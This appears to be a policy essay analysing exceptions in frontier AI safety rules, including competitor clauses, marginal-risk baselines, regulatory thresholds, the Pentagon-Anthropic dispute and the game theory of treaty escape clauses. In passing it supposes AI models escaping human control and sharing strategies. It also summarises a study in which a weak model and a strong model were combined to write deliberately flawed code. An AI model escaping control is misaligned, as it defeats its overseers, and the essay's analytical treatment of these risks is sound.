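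California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, addresses the baseline directly. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes danger from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore discount a danger because the information is in a library book, but not because a competitor's chatbot provides it. This condition blocks much of the risk creep that the definitions in company frameworks allow.

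#### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The European Code also reduces a developer's duties for a model that closely resembles one already judged safe. The developer can choose as its reference a model that has gone through the Code's full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI. It can also choose any model on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, if it knows enough about that model and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. An older model can therefore serve as the standard of safety without having passed the assessment.

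The new model counts as similarly safe for a given risk if it creates no materially different scenario of harm, scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, and has no known difference that would materially increase the risk. The developer must leave a margin for uncertainty. If the model qualifies, the developer does not have to give outside evaluators free access to it to study that risk after release. If it qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer also does not have to send the AI Office updates every six months. Nor does the developer have to publish a summary of its report on a similarly safe model.

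The Code allows a developer to disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase risk, and once the new model has been through its own assessment, it can serve as the next reference. This avoids repeating work on near-identical models, but it could let small increases in risk add up across a single company's successive models. Requiring every successor to be compared with the first reference as well would close this gap.

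The AI Office receives the developer's reasons for treating a model as similarly safe and can challenge them, but the developer does not need its approval first. Developers must submit their reports unredacted unless national security laws that bind them require redactions, so American secrecy law could keep part of a report from a European regulator. A smaller exception in the Code has much tighter conditions. A developer may submit its report up to 15 business days late, but only if it sends an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

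### Which developers are large enough to count

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties, including publishing and following a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's legislature originally set the threshold in its RAISE Act at $100 million in computing costs. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's.

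There are good reasons to exempt small developers. Writing a safety framework and running evaluations costs a firm of twenty people about as much as it costs OpenAI, and a model far behind the frontier can seldom do new kinds of harm. The exemption is not special pleading either, because every developer of the same size gets it. But California's heaviest duties depend on revenue, which mainly reflects what a company can afford. A laboratory with billions from investors and no product to sell would avoid them, however dangerous its model.

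Limits on computing power also become less effective over time. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, far below California's limit.

The EU's threshold may instead cover too many models. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Code's chairs warned that hundreds of models may exceed that figure within a few years. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they say they drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They ask the Commission to consider raising the threshold, adding capability tests, or giving developers a quick way to contest the presumption.

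Raising the limit would not necessarily weaken the Act, because its definition of systemic risk covers only capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. But as those models improve, a model that could help someone build a weapon in 2025 may stop meeting this definition even though it is still just as useful for building one.

### Postponement as an exception in time

Legislators can also leave a threshold unchanged but delay when it takes effect. The EU did this in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus came into force six days before the main duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved the start from 2 August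 2027 to 2 August 2028. It did not delay the separate duties for general-purpose models, to which the Code belongs.

Parliament and the Council gave two main reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise compliance. These obstacles are real, and a company can hardly be blamed for missing a standard that nobody has written. But they are also failures of public bodies and standard-setters, and the people the duties protect bear the consequences. The Commission had originally proposed to start the duties once the standards were ready, with the same two dates as a backstop. The final text has only the fixed dates, which gives everybody certainty, although legislators could move them again.

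For some systems the postponement will be permanent. Under the Act's grace period, a supplier that has lawfully put a single unit of a high-risk system on the market before the deadline can keep selling units of the same type without additional obligations, as long as the design does not change significantly. The later deadline gives suppliers sixteen more months, or twelve for regulated products, to bring systems under this protection. It also gives them a reason to launch early and then avoid improvements that would count as a significant change.

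The Omnibus loosens parts of the Act, but it also adds bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It lets the Commission reduce duties for AI in certain products, but only where other EU law gives equivalent protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. Under a similar standard, a developer that cited a rival's conduct to justify an exception would have to show that someone else was already providing the protection it wanted to drop.

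| Exception | Who decides | How long it lasts | Who is informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, military and national security | The state or supplier; perhaps a court later | No limit | Nobody |
| AI Act, Article 46 | National authority; the Commission if there is an objection | Limited, during assessment | The Commission and member states |
| EU Code, model weaker than an open one | The developer | While the comparison holds | No separate notice |
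| EU Code, similarly safe model | The developer | While the comparison holds | The AI Office |
| M-25-21 waiver | The agency's own chief AI officer | Until revoked | OMB |
| Digital Omnibus | Parliament and the Council | To December 2027 or August 2028; indefinitely for unchanged older systems | Everybody |

### "The other country will not slow down"

Many of these exceptions rest on the claim that a country cannot accept limits on AI because its rival will not. American officials make this claim openly. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", and in December 2025 the president justified an order against state AI laws partly by citing a race with adversaries for supremacy. Chinese leaders tend to put it differently. Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in January 2025 against disorderly competition and compared safety to the brakes of a car.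 A few months later Xi Jinping called for self-reliance in AI, which also assumes that China cannot depend on American restraint.

A government's claim that it needs an exception because of a rival is strongest when the rival is close behind and would not pause too. A pause by one country then delays a dangerous capability only by the length of its lead, and afterwards the less careful country has the most advanced systems and more influence over the rules. For military systems, a mistake could mean losing a war, a risk no government can responsibly dismiss.

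The United States and China can each cite the other as a reason not to slow down. The argument applies equally to both, and if both accept it, neither ever slows down, even if both would prefer to. Officials also tend to assert that the rival will not reciprocate instead of testing this with an offer. A government that sincerely believes only the rival's conduct prevents it from slowing down should welcome a mutual limit that both sides can verify. If it rejects even that, it is using the rival's behaviour as an excuse to pursue the lead for its own sake.

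The claim also applies to fewer safeguards than its users suggest, because many don't take much time. Rivalry is a reason to protect model weights more strongly, since a rival that steals them can catch up. And if the danger is that humans lose control of a system, it matters much less which country built it.

### The Pentagon asks Anthropic for an exception

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense wanted Anthropic to lift its limits on the department's use of its AI model Claude and allow all lawful purposes. Anthropic supplied Claude under a contract worth up to $200 million. It had already relaxed its general terms for some government work, such as analyzing foreign intelligence, but it still refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

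Its officials argued that Congress and the courts set limits on the armed forces and that a supplier should not add its own. This is a serious argument about democracy, since nobody elected Anthropic. The company replied that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law has not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible.

Anthropic refused for the final time on 26 February. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California suspended the measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public stance, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend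 a separate designation.

The phrase "all lawful purposes" sets few AI-specific limits on military use, because the AI laws described above hardly restrict it. The EU's Act and the Council of Europe's convention exclude military use, OMB's memorandum does not cover national security systems, and SB 53 does not count lawful federal activity as a source of catastrophic risk. American forces still have to obey the Constitution, the laws of war and the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons, though the Pentagon can amend that directive. Anthropic's contract was one of the few AI-specific limits that the Pentagon could not waive on its own.

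The Pentagon could, however, change suppliers. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard but said the contract still protected limits much like Anthropic's. Whether or not those protections are as strong, the Pentagon no longer needed Anthropic's consent to obtain an advanced model.

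## Analysis of the argument that one more unsafe model adds little risk

Competitor clauses depend on an argument that a developer could put like this:

1. A rival has released a model with the dangerous capability.
2. The rival's safeguards are weaker than ours.
3. Anyone who wants to misuse such a model can use the rival's, so lowering our safeguards would barely change the total risk.
4. We may therefore lower our safeguards.

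The argument is most convincing when the rival's model is free to download, well known, just as capable, and easy to strip of its refusals. Its developer can't take it back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, treats this irreversibility as a defining feature of such releases. Meanwhile, the claimant's safeguards block honest questions from biologists and occupy engineers who could be working on other protections. A refusal would delay someone planning an attack by perhaps an afternoon before they switched models. In a case like this, the third premise is close to true.

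OpenAI faced a similar case in August 2025, when deciding whether to release its downloadable model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to stop refusing requests and then to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, as an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars might. They compared it with three downloadable rivals, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The retrained model was generally the best of the four at biology, but usually by a small margin. The researchers concluded that it posed "minimal marginal risk" over what people could already download.

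OpenAI hardly needed the comparison, though. Even the retrained model scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and the company had already placed o3 under its High threshold. A competitor clause matters when a model is above the threshold, because the argument then has to justify the decision by itself.

### How the baseline changes the verdict

Marginal risk depends on what the developer compares its model with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper found that developers' policies were inconsistent about which baseline applied. It warns that under post-AI baselines, each model can appear to add little risk while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

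A hypothetical example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose an amateur who attempts a dangerous project succeeds 8.5% of the time with help from a new model, and the developer's rule allows a model to raise the success rate by at most 2 percentage points.

| Baseline | Success rate at baseline | Added by the new model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 7.5 points | Over the limit |
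| The tools of 2023 | 2% | 6.5 points | Over the limit |
| The developer's own last model | 7% | 1.5 points | Within the limit |
| A rival's model | 8% | 0.5 points | Within the limit |

Every row describes the same model. With the third baseline, the developer can add up to 2 points at every release, a kind of drift that medical device regulators are familiar with.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in risk in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. In the example, adding half a percentage point to the rival's 8% is a relative increase of about 6%, but adding it to the no-AI rate of 1% would be a relative increase of 50%. A developer that reports relative increases will therefore look more careful when the existing risk is higher.

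For some dangers, a model's added risk can look small only in comparison with other AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates how often a type of harm would occur without language models, largely from historical rates, and then how much the models add. It notes that loss of control has no such baseline. Without AI, no AI could escape human control, so AI adds all of the risk.

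Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for lower safeguards if defences improved or dangerous information spread, but it excluded the effects of other companies' language models from the baseline because counting them could start a race to the bottom. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes the same position, because models without sufficient safeguards are already widespread and would make almost any model look acceptable by comparison.

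### Three things the claimant has to verify

Williams and colleagues break the claim down into three steps and identify a likely error at each.

First, the claimant must establish that the rival's model has crossed the capability threshold. It may overestimate the rival's model, especially if it relies on press releases and published test scores. Developers find it hard to tell whether even their own models have crossed a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter safeguards without being sure that the model required them.

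Second, the company must show that its rival's safeguards are weaker. It may underestimate them because companies keep some protections secret and two different techniques can work equally well. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous methods for judging even their own safeguards.

Third, the company must show that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. To do this, it must define a meaningful increase and work out which safeguards it can relax and by how much, but company frameworks do not explain any of this.

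At the first two steps, only errors that favour the exception change what the developer does. A developer that underestimates a rival's capability or overestimates its safeguards keeps its own protections in place. The risk of wrongly claiming the exception also grows with the number of rivals, since one sufficiently careless rival is enough to invoke it. If a developer checks ten well-protected rivals and has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging each one unsafe, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

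The gpt-oss study shows how hard even a careful comparison is. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models for misuse, so they acknowledge that they underestimated those models' worst-case capabilities. This error was on the cautious side because it made OpenAI's model look riskier by comparison. Two of the three rivals also came out too late for the tests that OpenAI ran with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, so the baseline changed while OpenAI was measuring it.

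### Whether misuse would stay the same

Even if the claimant gets the first two steps right, Williams and colleagues argue that misuse will stay at the same level only if three more conditions hold. They call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

The argument that one more unsafe model adds little risk assumes that people who want to cause harm know a rival's model will help them. They may not, since nobody advertises a model as good for building weapons. Some will use whichever model is best known. If a famous developer lowers its safeguards, it may help attackers who had never heard of the more dangerous alternative.

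The argument also requires that people can easily switch models. They often can, but Tse and colleagues note that the largest downloadable models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and modify, so they expect misuse of these models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Many capability thresholds concern people with modest technical training, who can't easily replace a chatbot with a model that needs a rack of servers unless somebody else hosts a copy without safeguards.

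Finally, the two models must not be more useful together than apart. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. In one experiment, they tried to get models to write working software with a deliberate security flaw in 300 cases. Strong models from Anthropic's Claude 3 family nearly always refused, while weaker downloadable models complied but often wrote poor code. They then gave the difficult but innocent part of the work to a strong model and the easy but harmful part to a weak one. The best version of Claude 3 never succeeded alone and one of the weak models succeeded in at most about 3% of cases, but together they succeeded in 43%.

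The gain varied a lot. Another weak model went from 24% alone to 50% with help, and a third reached only 4% with help. Language models also wrote the questions and graded the answers, and all these systems are now old. Even so, a jump from 3% to 43% is too large for grading errors to explain easily.

This result undermines the argument that a model adds little risk because a worse one is already available, since the worse one may be what makes the new model dangerous. But the strong model in the experiment had its safeguards on, and the attacker never had to break them, so a claimant could reply that the model's refusals were achieving less than everyone thought. The experiment is therefore better evidence against judging models one at a time than for any particular safeguard. It also did not test two poorly guarded models of similar ability working together, which is the situation a competitor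 clause would create.

### Adding up small risks

Misuse is the easiest case for the claimant, because an attacker who already has one good tool may not need a second. Accidents are different. Suppose that each poorly guarded model carries a 1% chance of causing a disaster over its lifetime, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one disaster from *n* models is then

1 − 0.99^*n*

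which gives 1.99% for two models, 4.9% for five and 9.6% for ten. The tenth model alone adds 0.91 percentage points, almost its full 1%. Nine careless rivals have done very little to make the claimant's own model less of a problem.

The calculation assumes that every model is equally dangerous and that the models do not affect one another. If escaped models could exchange code or strategies, as Williams and colleagues fear, the total risk would be higher. If the risks are correlated, it would be lower. In the extreme case, all ten models share one hidden flaw and either all fail or none do. The total risk then stays at 1%, and the last nine models add no risk.

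The risks from different models are probably partly correlated, because developers use similar methods. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a shared training method is unsound. If it is unsound, each model built with it has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, and if it is sound, there is no danger. Each model then carries a 1% risk, but ten of them together carry a risk of 0.1 × (1 − 0.9^10), or about 6.5%. A developer that uses correlation to argue that its model adds little risk should therefore say how strong the correlation is. This argument also implies that the developer's own model probably shares its rival's flaws, which is awkward for a company that presents itself as more careful.

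If each of ten successive decisions to release another unsafe model adds 5% to the current total risk, the total rises by a factor of 1.05^10 = 1.63, an increase of 63%. This assumes that developers withdraw no earlier model and that society's defences do not improve in the meantime. A 63% increase may be tolerable if the initial risk is tiny, but judging each decision only by the 5% it adds doesn't show whether the total is tiny or large.

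The newsletter post *marginal risk is bs* points out that such a rule is also easy to satisfy by taking smaller steps. Twenty decisions that each add 2.5% raise the total by 64%, about as much as before, though each one looks half as serious. The post also argues that ten companies each adding 1% a month will together add about 10% a month, which no single company's assessment would reveal.

### When everybody's contribution is close to zero

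A reader of that post objected with a calculation that seems to favour the claimant. In it, three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone. The first to build one decides the outcome, and the chance that its system is safe is only 10%. The chance of catastrophe is then 89.28%. With two developers it would be 86.4%, so the third adds only 2.88 percentage points. The post's author accepted that large dangers can be overdetermined in this way, meaning that they would happen even if any one contributor dropped out.

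But the three developers are identical, so each of them can call itself the third. Their marginal contributions add up to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the risk of catastrophe they create together, and no developer's assessment includes the rest. The third premise of the argument can therefore be true for every developer at once, and it holds more strongly as the total risk rises. Once all three have dropped their safeguards, it is also true that none of them can reduce the risk much by restoring its own.

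Courts have met this problem in cases of joint causation. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who was employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. None of the five companies protected him, but each can correctly say that he would have fallen ill even if it had done so. Under the usual legal test, a defendant is liable only if the harm would not have happened "but for" its conduct, so all five would escape liability. Courts in some jurisdictions drop the test in such cases and hold each company liable.

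The legal rule shows that the fourth premise does not follow from the third, because a contributor may have a duty to take precautions even if its precautions alone would not have prevented the harm. The rule does not refute the third premise itself, since a court decides afterwards who must pay, while the claimant is asking beforehand what its safeguards would change. Liability also gives each mine a reason to protect its workers, and if four of the five had done so, the worker would have stayed healthy.

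It is uncertain whether courts would treat AI developers like mine owners, and Williams and colleagues do not attempt a full legal analysis. But they expect a developer to be in a weak position if it recognised a danger, installed safeguards and then removed them because of a competitor, since it could hardly call the harm unforeseeable. OpenAI has promised to acknowledge any such change publicly, which would supply part of the evidence.

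### "At least as good" in European transport

Developers are right that other industries assess risk by comparison. In European transport regulation, the GAMAB principle, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

GAMAB only superficially resembles a competitor clause. It holds newcomers to the state of the art, so the standard should rise as technology improves, whereas a competitor clause ties the standard to a rival with poor safeguards and lowers it when that rival gets worse. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut its safety measures because a competitor has killed more passengers.

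Whether a new model replaces existing ones also matters. *MARIA* (2025), a method for assessing AI systems that take over an existing process, makes a reasonable case for relative assessment, because the absolute risk of the old process is often unknown and the user only needs to know whether the new one is worse. If a hospital swaps one diagnostic system for another of equal quality, the number of errors stays about the same. But a new AI model usually enters the market alongside its rivals, so its risks add to theirs.

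Williams and colleagues mention one field, virus research, where similar reasoning to the developers' occurs. If several laboratories already work with a virus, the added risk from one more laboratory may seem fairly low. However, those laboratories work under strict regulatory oversight.

The Frontier Model Forum, which warned of risk creep, suggests that developers could promise safeguards as strict as the current ecosystem's and share enough information for others to compare them. This would be close to GAMAB if it meant matching the best-protected models, but if it meant matching the average, the standard would fall whenever someone released a poorly protected model.

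### Testing the remedies

A fixed historical baseline stops this drift. The Forum objects that a baseline from 2023 becomes outdated as the world changes for reasons unrelated to AI, and that developers may not be able to sustain one without common standards. The first problem seems manageable, since a developer could update the baseline for new textbooks, laboratory equipment and vaccines while leaving out other AI models, much as California's SB 53 does. The second is more serious for a company acting alone. A fixed baseline also does not address accident risk that accumulates across models, since ten models can each pass the test and still carry a combined risk of 9.6%.

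A cap on total risk would address that directly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites numerical limits from other industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) recommends that Anthropic move in this direction, from qualitative thresholds to quantitative ones tied to risk.

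But these limits apply to each flight hour or each plant, so the total risk still grows with the number of aircraft or reactors. A cap on total risk would have to be divided among developers, and somebody would have to allocate the shares. For the combined risk of ten independent models to stay below 2%, each could contribute only about 0.2%, and there would be room for an eleventh developer only if the others accepted smaller shares. The risk estimates would also be far less reliable than in aviation, which has decades of records of component failures. A cap is probably the right idea, but no developer can apply it alone, and nobody can yet measure the total risk well enough to enforce it.

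Outside verification of the rival's safeguards is more practical. It is easiest for downloadable models, which anyone with enough computing power can test. For closed models, it depends on the developer's cooperation. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an assessment with enough access to a company's systems to put a bound on risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. METR thinks such assessments could be repeated periodically, though it is judging its own work. A careless rival is also the least likely to give an evaluator access. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey for the Future of Life Institute's index.

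Verification would reduce errors in the first two premises but would not address the third and fourth. It would still be valuable to require a developer claiming the exception to keep its safeguards in place until an independent evaluator had confirmed the rival's capability and weaker protection, whereas OpenAI's clause lets OpenAI confirm these itself.

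## Game theory of escape clauses, and the treaty data that test it

Game theorists have shown that an escape clause can make an agreement last longer, even though it appears to weaken the threshold. A party that cannot bend a rule in a bad year may break it and leave the agreement for good. Whether the clause helps depends largely on what a party must give up to use it and whether others can see that it has done so.

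### Why a way out can hold an agreement together

The usual model is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two parties choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gains by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If they expect to play many more rounds, each may cooperate for fear that defecting would make the other stop cooperating. Under the harshest threat, a single defection ends cooperation for good.

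The threat of punishment works badly when parties face shocks. A government may want to keep its tariffs low and still find, a month before an election, that cheap imports are closing steel mills in districts it needs to win. According to Rosendorff and Milner's *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke argued that governments unsure of their own domestic politics will choose agreements that punish a defection for only a few rounds, and will cooperate less as a result. Rosendorff and Milner suggest instead letting a party in trouble break the rule for one round, provided that it visibly accepts a penalty and then complies again. The other side tolerates this because it may need the same exception later.

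In their model, two identical countries trade one good. Each government cares about its consumers, its tariff revenue and the profits of its own firm, and the weight it gives to profits changes unpredictably from one period to the next. When the pressure to protect the firm is low, the government would gain less from raising tariffs than it would pay to use the escape clause, so it keeps its promise. When the pressure is high, it pays to use the clause, unless the cost is so high that it would rather defect outright and lose the agreement.

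A numerical example shows where the limits on the fee come from. Suppose each party gets 3 per round when both cooperate and 1 when both defect, while a party that defects on a cooperator gets 5. Each party values a payoff in the next round at 0.8 of the same payoff now (its discount factor), and any defection ends cooperation for good. All future rounds are then worth 3 × 0.8/0.2 = 12 under cooperation and 1 × 0.8/0.2 = 4 under defection, so a defector loses 12 − 4 = 8 in future value. In an ordinary round it gains only 5 − 3 = 2 by defecting, so both parties cooperate.

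Now suppose a one-off shock raises the payoff from defecting to 14. The gain is 11, more than the 8 at stake, so the party defects and the agreement ends, although both sides would have preferred to keep it. With an escape clause, the party can take the 14, pay a fee, and return to cooperating in the next round. The table shows the total value of each choice over this round and all later ones.

| Situation | Comply | Pay the fee and return | Defect for good | Best choice |
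|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary round, fee of 1 | 15 | 16 | 9 | Pay and return |
| Ordinary round, fee of 5 | 15 | 12 | 9 | Comply |
| Ordinary round, fee of 9 | 15 | 8 | 9 | Comply |
| Shock, fee of 1 | 15 | 25 | 18 | Pay and return |
| Shock, fee of 5 | 15 | 21 | 18 | Pay and return |
| Shock, fee of 9 | 15 | 17 | 18 | Defect |

With any fee between 2 and 8, as with the fee of 5, the parties comply in ordinary rounds and pay to leave only in the shock. Below 2, leaving becomes routine. If both sides leave in every round, each gets the mutual-defection payoff of 1, minus the fee, and the agreement restrains neither of them. Above 8, a party does better by defecting outright than by using the official exit, so the clause has no effect.

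The other party has reason to accept a temporary exit. Suppose it gets 0 in the round when its partner leaves. It can then expect 12 from renewed cooperation if the partner returns, but only 4 if cooperation collapses. It does even better if it receives the fee as compensation. Similarly, world trade rules often require a country that raises one barrier to lower another or accept equivalent barriers from the exporters it has hurt.

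A fee also removes some of the need to investigate a party's claim. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, consider governments that have private information about the pressure they face. In the example, nobody has to verify the shock, because a party that stands to gain only 2 will not pay 5 to fake one. However, willingness to pay shows only how much a party wants to leave, not whether it is greedy or desperate.

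The range of workable fees depends on how much the parties care about the future. At a discount factor of 0.6, the future loss falls to 3, so only a fee between 2 and 3 works. At 0.5, the loss falls to 2, and no fee can separate the shock from an ordinary round. Rosendorff and Milner write that an escape clause can sustain cooperation at any discount factor if the fee is low enough, but their claim is weaker than it sounds because they count a paid exit as cooperation. An AI developer that believes the next two years will settle who leads for good puts little weight on later rounds. There may be no fee that such a developer would pay in a crisis but not in an ordinary round.

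### Exits go where they are cheapest

If the burden of leaving determines how often parties leave, they should use easy exits more than difficult ones. Rosendorff and Milner find this pattern in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that governed most world trade until the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it in 1995. Article XIX of the GATT let a country restrict imports that were seriously injuring one of its industries. The country had to meet a high standard of proof and either compensate the exporters or face retaliation. Countries used Article XIX 150 times between 1950 and 1994.

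Anti-dumping rules let countries do much the same thing without owing compensation, because the importing country accuses the exporter of unfair behaviour. The rules allow an extra duty on goods that foreign firms sell at less than fair value, and countries invoked them more than 2,000 times from 1970 onwards. Some governments avoided both procedures and pressed exporters to limit their own sales "voluntarily".

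Negotiators responded in the Uruguay Round of trade talks, which created the WTO, by banning the voluntary limits and making Article XIX easier to use. A country could now invoke it without having to offer compensation or face lawful retaliation for the first three years. Schwartz and Sykes, in *The Economic Structure of Renegotiation and Dispute Resolution in the WTO/GATT System*, similarly argue that governments introduced the WTO's formal sanctions to reduce the penalty for a breach, which the GATT had left to unilateral retaliation and damage to reputation.

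The counts fit the theory but are an imperfect test of it, because one surge of imports can lead to many anti-dumping cases and some exporters really do sell below fair value. An article on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, describes a more direct test. Industries with more variable import growth were less likely to face new anti-dumping and safeguard tariffs, as one would expect if governments reserve these tariffs for unusual surges. The factors in a related theory by Bagwell and Staiger mattered at least as much as the usual political ones.

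An escape clause can also become too difficult to use. Europe's Exchange Rate Mechanism, which kept currencies within agreed bands, became less tolerant of adjustments as its members moved towards a single currency. Britain and Italy left in 1992. Rosendorff and Milner treat their departure as an example of the instability that comes with rigidity, though currency speculators and high German interest rates surely played a large part.

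AI developers also have easier and harder ways out of their safety commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic must publicly account for any use of their explicit competitor clauses. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft can get some of the same relief without that publicity through their shifting definitions of a dangerous capability. If the trade evidence is any guide, stricter conditions on explicit clauses will mostly push developers towards shifting definitions unless those are restricted too.

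It is also unclear whether publicity is a strong enough deterrent. A few months' lead with a frontier model may be worth billions of dollars, and an awkward announcement seems minor by comparison. But the announcement could hurt the company much more if customers leave, staff resign or legislators react. Nobody has measured these effects, so it is unknown whether the fee in OpenAI's clause corresponds to the 1, the 5 or the 9 in the example.

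### How one exit can set off the rest

In Rosendorff and Milner's model, the shock comes from outside the agreement, for example from a fall in the price of foreign steel. Under a competitor clause, the shock is another developer's exit, so one party's use of the clause can give the next party grounds to use its own.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) worked out how such chains behave. He assumed that each person joins in once enough others have done so for the benefits to that person to exceed the costs. He called this number of others the person's threshold, but "trigger number" avoids confusion with safety thresholds.

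Suppose each of ten developers has a trigger number, which is how many others must lower their safeguards before it lowers its own, and these numbers run from 0 to 9. The developer with trigger number 0 goes first, which is enough for the second to follow, then the third, until all ten have lowered their safeguards. If the second developer's trigger number were 2 instead of 1, the first would still lower its safeguards, but the other nine would keep theirs because each would need at least two others to go first. This change raises the average trigger number only from 4.5 to 4.6.

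Someone who saw only the results would probably call the first industry reckless and the second responsible, though the two are almost identical. The published frameworks contain little sign that exceptions are spreading, but they could look the same in an industry where a single decision would make the shared thresholds unravel.

OpenAI's competitor clause has a trigger number of 1, meaning that a single rival with a dangerous, poorly protected model is enough to activate it. If every developer had such a clause and used it at the first opportunity, one careless company would release all the others from their commitments at once. Requiring three careless rivals would prevent this, but careful developers would have to put up with the first two for longer. A clause only gives permission, so a developer whose policy has a trigger of 1 may privately be willing to wait for five. Nobody outside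 the company knows that private number, and the company may not know it either.

Unconditional promises can stop a cascade, and they are most useful when they come from developers that would otherwise be among the first to follow. In the earlier example of ten developers with numbers from 0 to 9, if the developer with the number 4 promises never to lower its safeguards, only four developers lower theirs and six keep them. If the developer with the number 9 makes the same promise instead, the other nine still lower theirs.

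Conditional commitments can also raise standards. Suppose each of ten developers would add an expensive safeguard if at least one other had already done so. All ten are willing, but none adds it because each is waiting for another to start. If one developer added it unconditionally, the other nine would follow. A joint pledge that takes effect once enough developers have signed would achieve the same result without anyone having to go first. The assumption is plausible, since many people in laboratory games do cooperate on condition that others do.

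Anthropic's Appendix A contains a very demanding condition of this kind, because the duty to match competitors applies only if all of them are careful. If all developers adopted that wording, they could settle at a high standard together, but one careless company could undo it. The appendix's trigger for strengthening individual safeguards is better, because a single competitor's example is enough.

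A stronger version would be a ratchet, in which a developer matches stricter safeguards once a few rivals have adopted them and keeps them even if those rivals later back out. Developers would be reluctant to agree to a commitment they could never reverse, which is the same problem Rosendorff and Milner identify in treaties without escape clauses. Allowing a temporary and costly exit might make developers more willing to accept a ratchet.

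### What the trade data show

Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, used world trade to test the claim that flexibility makes governments promise more. They compared states that had a domestic anti-dumping law, and could therefore use the trade regime's main flexibility provision, with states that had no such law.

Kucik and Reinhardt modelled the choice to adopt an anti-dumping law as well as the law's apparent effects, because causation can run both ways. A government that already plans to open its markets may pass such a law to prepare for the complaints, and they did find that states joining the WTO were more likely to adopt one. After correcting for this, they found that states with an anti-dumping law were significantly more likely to join the WTO, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs, and charged lower tariffs in practice.

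This is the best statistical support for the theory, and it counts against the view that exceptions simply weaken a rule. But corrections of this kind usually rely on a factor that affects whether a country adopts the law and does not otherwise affect its trade policy, and it is hard to find a convincing one. Ordinary tariff figures also tend to leave out anti-dumping duties, so they can miss cases where a country lowers its official tariffs and takes back part of the concession through those duties.

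Two other economists, Michael Moore and Maurizio Zanardi, found no support for the "safety valve" idea in the countries they studied, and in some of them anti-dumping actions may even have held back tariff cuts. In the European Union, larger tariff cuts in the Uruguay Round made later anti-dumping investigations more likely, probably both because the option of anti-dumping action had made deep cuts politically possible and because governments afterwards undid some of what they had promised.

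### What the human rights data show

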